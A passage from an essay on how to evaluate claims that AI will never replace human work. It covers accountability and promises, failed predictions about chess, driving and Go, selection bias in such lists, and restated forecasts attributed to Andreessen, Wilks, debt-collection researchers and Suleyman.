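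A ceiling that stops AI from going far beyond the median professional doesn't stop it from reaching professional level, so it doesn't protect anyone's job. If AI and a purchasing manager both get 95% of the best possible terms and the AI costs a hundredth as much, the company has a strong reason to choose the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly relevant to fears of superhuman manipulators, and it gives professionals no reason to expect that AI will fall short of them.

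### Giving one's word

The last argument is that some acts need a person whom others can hold responsible. A slide that circulates online, said to come from a 1979 IBM training course, states that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. A more developed version comes from philosophy. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin pointed out that saying "I promise" makes a promise rather than describing anything, and that it does so only if the right person says it in the right circumstances.

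In a negotiation, both sides make promises until the contract is signed, and often afterwards. A promise puts the person who makes it under an obligation, and others rely on it largely because breaking it can lead to lost money, a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience. A program has no money of its own, and punishing it would be pointless, so if it writes "we will deliver by Friday", it seems to produce the words of a promise without making one.

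The same reasoning applies to most human negotiators, though. When a purchasing manager signs a $2 million contract, the money is owed by her company, which has no conscience either. The company can make promises because the law treats it as a person that can own property and appear in court. Nothing obviously prevents it from making them through software, and in some places it already can. Under a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

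In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a mistake its chatbot had made. The chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which was against the airline's policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to compensate him. The chatbot didn't need to be accountable for what it had written, because the company could be held accountable instead.

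Personal promises are harder to replace. People trust a promise like "I'll make sure your order goes out first" because the speaker will be embarrassed, and may lose a friend, if it's broken. A company that uses AI could offer a different guarantee, such as an automatic payment for each day of delay. Many suppliers might prefer the money, but some would rather have a person to call, and a better model wouldn't change that.

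The case for requiring a person is even stronger for a ceasefire or a treaty. Citizens can vote out a leader who signs away territory, and they may reasonably refuse to be bound by an agreement that nobody answers for. This argument rests on a rule about who may decide, not on how well AI bargains. Societies can change such rules, though they may have good reasons to keep this one for centuries. Saying "never" about treaties is therefore more defensible than saying it about supply contracts, as long as it means that nobody will allow it.

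A rule that requires a person to sign off on work may still protect few jobs. In the earlier example, where a renewal takes five hours and checking it takes 15 minutes, one accountable person could sign off on work that used to take 20 people.

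## Judging a particular denial

The usual examples of denials that turned out to be wrong, about chess, driving and Go, look less impressive once you check what people actually wrote. These examples are often the reply to a new confident denial.

### What people originally wrote

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He accepted that a program might become good enough to beat everyone, but thought it would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. He called this a speculation and warned that his opinions might change. Ernest Davis revisited the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after IBM's Deep Blue lost its first match against Garry Kasparov. Davis considered the prediction already disproved, because the program could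 beat almost anyone but couldn't even answer the question "What is checkmate?" Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following year, which showed that Hofstadter was wrong to think a program would need general intelligence to win.

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that turning left across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is hard to imagine anyone finding the rules a driver follows. They were applying the theory about explicit rules that *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) had proposed. The evidence at the time supported them, since every vehicle in a driverless desert race run by the US military in 2004 broke down or got stuck within eight miles.

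Later writers made the claim sound stronger or weaker. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote that, according to the original book, driving in traffic could not be automated. In a later book, they wrote that the original predicted driving would remain a human task "for the foreseeable future". Only the first version rules out automation forever. Google announced its self-driving cars in 2010, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. The theory failed because, as Autor later explained, machines can infer the rules from human examples.

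In the best-known forecast about Go, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat humans at the game. This wasn't a denial that it would ever happen, and it happened 19 years later.

Confident predictions of success have been no more accurate. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, which is still not true.

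Forecasts about truck driving went from overconfident denials to overconfident predictions of automation. *RoboTruckers* (Karen Levy, 2021) collects some of the later forecasts. A 2016 White House report predicted that self-driving technology would threaten or substantially alter 80% to 100% of heavy-truck driving jobs, and Goldman Sachs predicted that trucking would lose about 300,000 jobs a year. Levy expected the change to be gradual rather than sudden, partly because truckers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers. She notes that a famous 120-mile beer delivery by a self-driving truck had a safety driver on board and an escort of four police cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks.

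### Why a list of failed denials proves little

Events can refute an undated denial but never confirm it, so anyone who collects only settled denials will find that all of them failed, however good the forecasters were. People are also more likely to remember a famous expert's mistake than a dull remark that is still correct.

Suppose people made 1,000 such denials in 2006. If each had a 2% chance of failing every year, about 330 would have failed by 2026. If the yearly chance was 5%, about 640 would have. Either way, a writer could fill a page with 20 striking failures, and a reader couldn't tell from the page which rate was correct. Examples of denials that haven't failed wouldn't show the rate either, since some of them may fail next year.

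A fair sample would have to be chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out. Researchers could collect every forecast about the limits of machines from a fixed set of newspapers and journals between 1960 and 2000, and copy out the exact words before looking up the outcomes. They would separate flat denials from hedged ones, and claims about capability from claims about jobs. Then they would calculate the share of all denials that had failed after 10, 20 and 30 years, and do the same for promises. The 2016 survey of AI researchers comes closest because it fixed its 32 tasks in advance, but respondents were asked for probabilities rather than denials.

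Until someone builds such a sample, the famous failures are a good reason not to give AI a zero chance of doing a task, but a forecaster can't use them to decide whether the chance should be 20% or 80%.

### Forecasts about one's own profession

The 2016 survey also asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do four jobs, including their own. Grace and colleagues report the median answers grouped by where respondents studied as undergraduates.

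| Years from 2016 until AI can do the job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |

All three groups thought their own job would last much longer than a surgeon's. The questions about the four jobs had the same wording, so the gap can't come from the usual difference between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. No company has automated the whole job yet, but OpenAI's agents can already do many research tasks that take a person hours, so even 80 years now looks far too long.

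Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the professions, has observed that professionals readily expect AI to transform other professions but not their own. He bases this impression on many conversations rather than a measurement, but the survey is consistent with it.

Self-interest is one explanation, and another is that people know their own work in detail but other people's only from outside. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) argues that predictions of the imminent automation of office work underestimate what other people's jobs involve. If so, the researchers' dates for surgeons may be too early, and their dates for themselves too late. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask both surgeons and AI researchers about both jobs, then wait to see which forecasts were right.

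When professionals say whether AI will take their own jobs, a yes is much stronger evidence than a no, because it goes against their interest. Suppose 90% of professionals whose jobs are safe say so, and 80% of those whose jobs are not safe say the same. Someone who thinks a job has a 50% chance of being safe should raise that only to 53% after hearing the professional say "my job is safe", because the professional would probably have said so anyway. If the professional says that AI will take the job, the chance that it is safe falls to 33%.

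These figures apply to an opinion given without reasons. An insider who explains the work gives evidence that others can check, such as how often a supplier reveals its real limit only over lunch. Insiders are usually the best source on what a job involves, but not on what AI will be able to do. Hinton's forecast about radiologists had the opposite weakness, since he knew a lot about AI and much less about hospitals.

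### Seven steps

The same steps work for denials and for promises.

1. Find the original words. Separate what the speaker said from what a reporter or a headline writer made of it.
2. Decide which meaning of "never" the speaker has in mind, from "impossible" to "not soon".
3. Look for a mechanism, meaning something specific that would stop AI (or, for a promise, make it succeed by the date).
4. Ask what result would change the speaker's mind. If you can't ask, work out what the mechanism predicts and how someone could test it.
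5. Compare the claim with current measurements, and check how old the tested systems were.
6. Consider what the speaker knows and what they stand to gain. Interest is a reason to check the argument, not to reject it.
7. Restate the claim with a date and a probability.

The first step is often enough to judge a denial, because many famous denials were guesses that someone else made sound certain. The probabilities in the four restated claims below are rough estimates, and the speakers might choose others.

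### Marc Andreessen on venture capital

Venture capitalists fund young companies in return for a share of them. In 2025 Marc Andreessen, one of the best known, discussed on a podcast whether AI would take over this work. Fortune quoted him as saying that it was "possible" the work was timeless, that he didn't want to be definitive, and that venture capital "may be one of the last remaining fields" people still do. But the article began with a much stronger claim, that he was predicting at least one job, his own, was safe from AI.

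That claim is about the order in which AI will take over jobs. It would be true if AI took over everything else by 2035 and venture capital in 2036, so we can't infer from it how long anyone's career will last.

Andreessen's reason is that choosing companies is a small part of the job, and that most of it is relationships and helping founders cope with pressure. Axios' *VC balances AI potential with avoiding its own extinction* reports that his partner Ben Horowitz accepted that AI might become better at choosing, but argued that investors also need access to the best companies, which depends on their relationships and reputation. Horowitz's point about access is the strongest part of the case, because a better model wouldn't automatically change whom founders want to work with. Andreessen also argued that venture capital must be an art because even the most successful investors are often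 wrong. That is a poor argument, because a low success rate shows that picking winners is hard and partly luck, but not that people do it better than software could.

He has decades of experience with founders, and his firm backed Facebook and Airbnb. It also earns its fees from clients who believe its partners are worth paying for. Axios compares him to a frog praising its own swimming as the water heats up, but adds that he isn't necessarily wrong. A good test would be whether sought-after founders take money from a fund with no human partners when a traditional firm offers the same terms.

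His own statement is a reasonable guess, but too vague to be much use. The claim that his job is safe goes well beyond what he said. A better version would be:

> There is an 80% chance that at the end of 2035 people still make the final decision on most new investments at American venture capital firms that manage more than $1 billion.

### Leighton Wilks on negotiators

The flat statement that AI will assist human negotiators rather than replace them comes from the University of Calgary article's summary of Wilks' views. His quoted words are more careful. He says that without trust you're "probably" not going to get a result that benefits both sides, and that it is "unclear" how AI can establish trust.

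The article mixes a claim about an occupation with several about what AI can do. It reports him as saying that AI can't handle spontaneity because it is constrained by its programming. That describes older software. In the property exercise, students could type whatever they liked to GPT-5, and it still got the larger share of the pie. The article also says that chatbots struggle with creativity and building relationships. But pairs of GPT-5 found better trades than pairs of students did, evidently without needing to build a long relationship first, although each was negotiating with a copy of itself.

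The argument about trust is better, and it can be tested. If people don't trust an AI, they should tell it less about what they care about, and the two should find fewer good trades. Researchers could have people negotiate over several issues with an AI, tell only half of them that it is an AI, and compare how much the deals are worth to both sides combined. If the two groups' deals were worth the same, Wilks would lose his main argument about text negotiations, though he could still say that talks in person are different.

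Wilks has taught and practised negotiation for more than ten years, so his account of what good negotiators do deserves attention. But he has a mild conflict of interest, because he also sells negotiation training. The article ends by inviting readers to register for his course, as did an earlier version a month before. He does, however, recommend AI for practice and preparation.

He is probably right that companies will still need human negotiators for some years. Most of his reasons for thinking so were already weak in 2025, and the experiments since then have made them weaker. He could defend this version, whose second half uses the mixture forecast:

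> There is a 90% chance that at the end of 2030 large companies will still have people negotiate most of their supply contracts worth more than $1 million a year, and about a 50% chance that AI will have reached the professional level by then.

### The debt-collection researchers on persuasion

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers recovered less money than human ones, and suggested that getting people to do something costly "may remain an important area of comparative advantage for humans". The suggestion is hedged, and it is also weaker than it sounds, because humans can have a comparative advantage in a task even if AI is better at it.

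A person has a comparative advantage over AI in a task if they would give up less other work to do it than the AI would, even if the AI is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI could check 100 contracts or collect $2,000 of debt, and a person could check two contracts or collect $1,000. The AI is better at both, but to collect $1,000 it would give up checking 50 contracts, while the person would give up checking only two. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in collecting debt. This protects the person's job only if AI is scarce. If the company can cheaply run a second copy, it will have AI do both tasks.

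The researchers' explanation is that promises to a machine feel less binding, and they have data on this from a randomised experiment. Borrowers who spoke to an AI on the first call were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. But the AI's calls were also 31 seconds shorter on average, which suggests that the AI was simply worse at conversation, and a current model might well fix that.

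The software also improved during the study. Upgrades in late 2021 raised the amount that AI callers collected in the first five days by 3 percentage points, about a quarter of the roughly 12-point gap with human callers on day five. The company's total hardly changed, because the human callers who took over on day six then collected less. But a gap that shrinks that much within a few months is weak evidence of a lasting human advantage.

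Choi and colleagues have no obvious stake in the answer, and they know this evidence better than anyone. Theirs is the best supported of the four claims as far as the callers they studied are concerned. It's much less certain for "a future where AI is ubiquitous", as they put it, because the systems were so old and because people may come to feel differently about promises to machines. A new trial could settle this version:

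> If researchers publish a randomised trial by the end of 2029 that uses a voice model released in 2026 or later, there is a 40% chance that borrowers called only by people will have repaid at least 2 percentage points more after a year than borrowers called only by AI.

### Mustafa Suleyman on office work

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a prediction in the other direction. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people do at a computer. The 18 months end in August 2027.

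The headline of Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, turned Suleyman's "most" tasks into "all white-collar work". When an interviewer raised the prediction in June, Suleyman correctly objected that he had said tasks, not jobs (quoted in IT Magazine's *Microsofts KI-Chef*). But he then said people could argue about whether automation would take a few years, a decade or 20 years. That meant giving up the date, the most useful part of his prediction. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported this as a reversal.

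The distinction between tasks and jobs is also less reassuring than he suggested. Punto Informatico's *Suleyman di Microsoft ritratta* argues that if AI does about 70% of the work, the remaining 30% will rarely keep the same number of people busy. If each case needs only 30% as much human work, a firm would need more than three times as many cases to keep everyone employed.

Suleyman pointed to the growth of computing power and to programmers already using AI for most of their code. These support a forecast of rapid progress, but they don't explain how law firms and accountants would change who does and signs their work within 18 months. Angelo cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report that found lawyers and accountants were still trying AI out on specific tasks such as reviewing documents, with only marginal gains in productivity. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues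 that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He has a stake in the slow view too, having defended it publicly for years, but he allows that self-improving AI could change the forecast.

As the head of a large AI division, Suleyman presumably sees systems before the public does, but that doesn't mean he knows what an accountant does all day. Microsoft sells AI tools for professional work, which gave him a reason to predict rapid automation in February, and perhaps a reason to calm people down in June.

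If he meant that firms would hand over most of this work by August 2027, he will almost certainly be wrong. If he meant only that AI would be able to do it, nobody can score the prediction without a list of tasks and a standard. A random sample of real work would supply both:

Take 1,000 computer tasks chosen at random from those that American lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff did in February 2026. There is a 30% chance that by 31 August 2027 an AI working alone could do more than half of them well enough for the employer to accept. There is a 2% chance that most employers of such staff will by then have AI do more than half of these kinds of task without a person checking each result.
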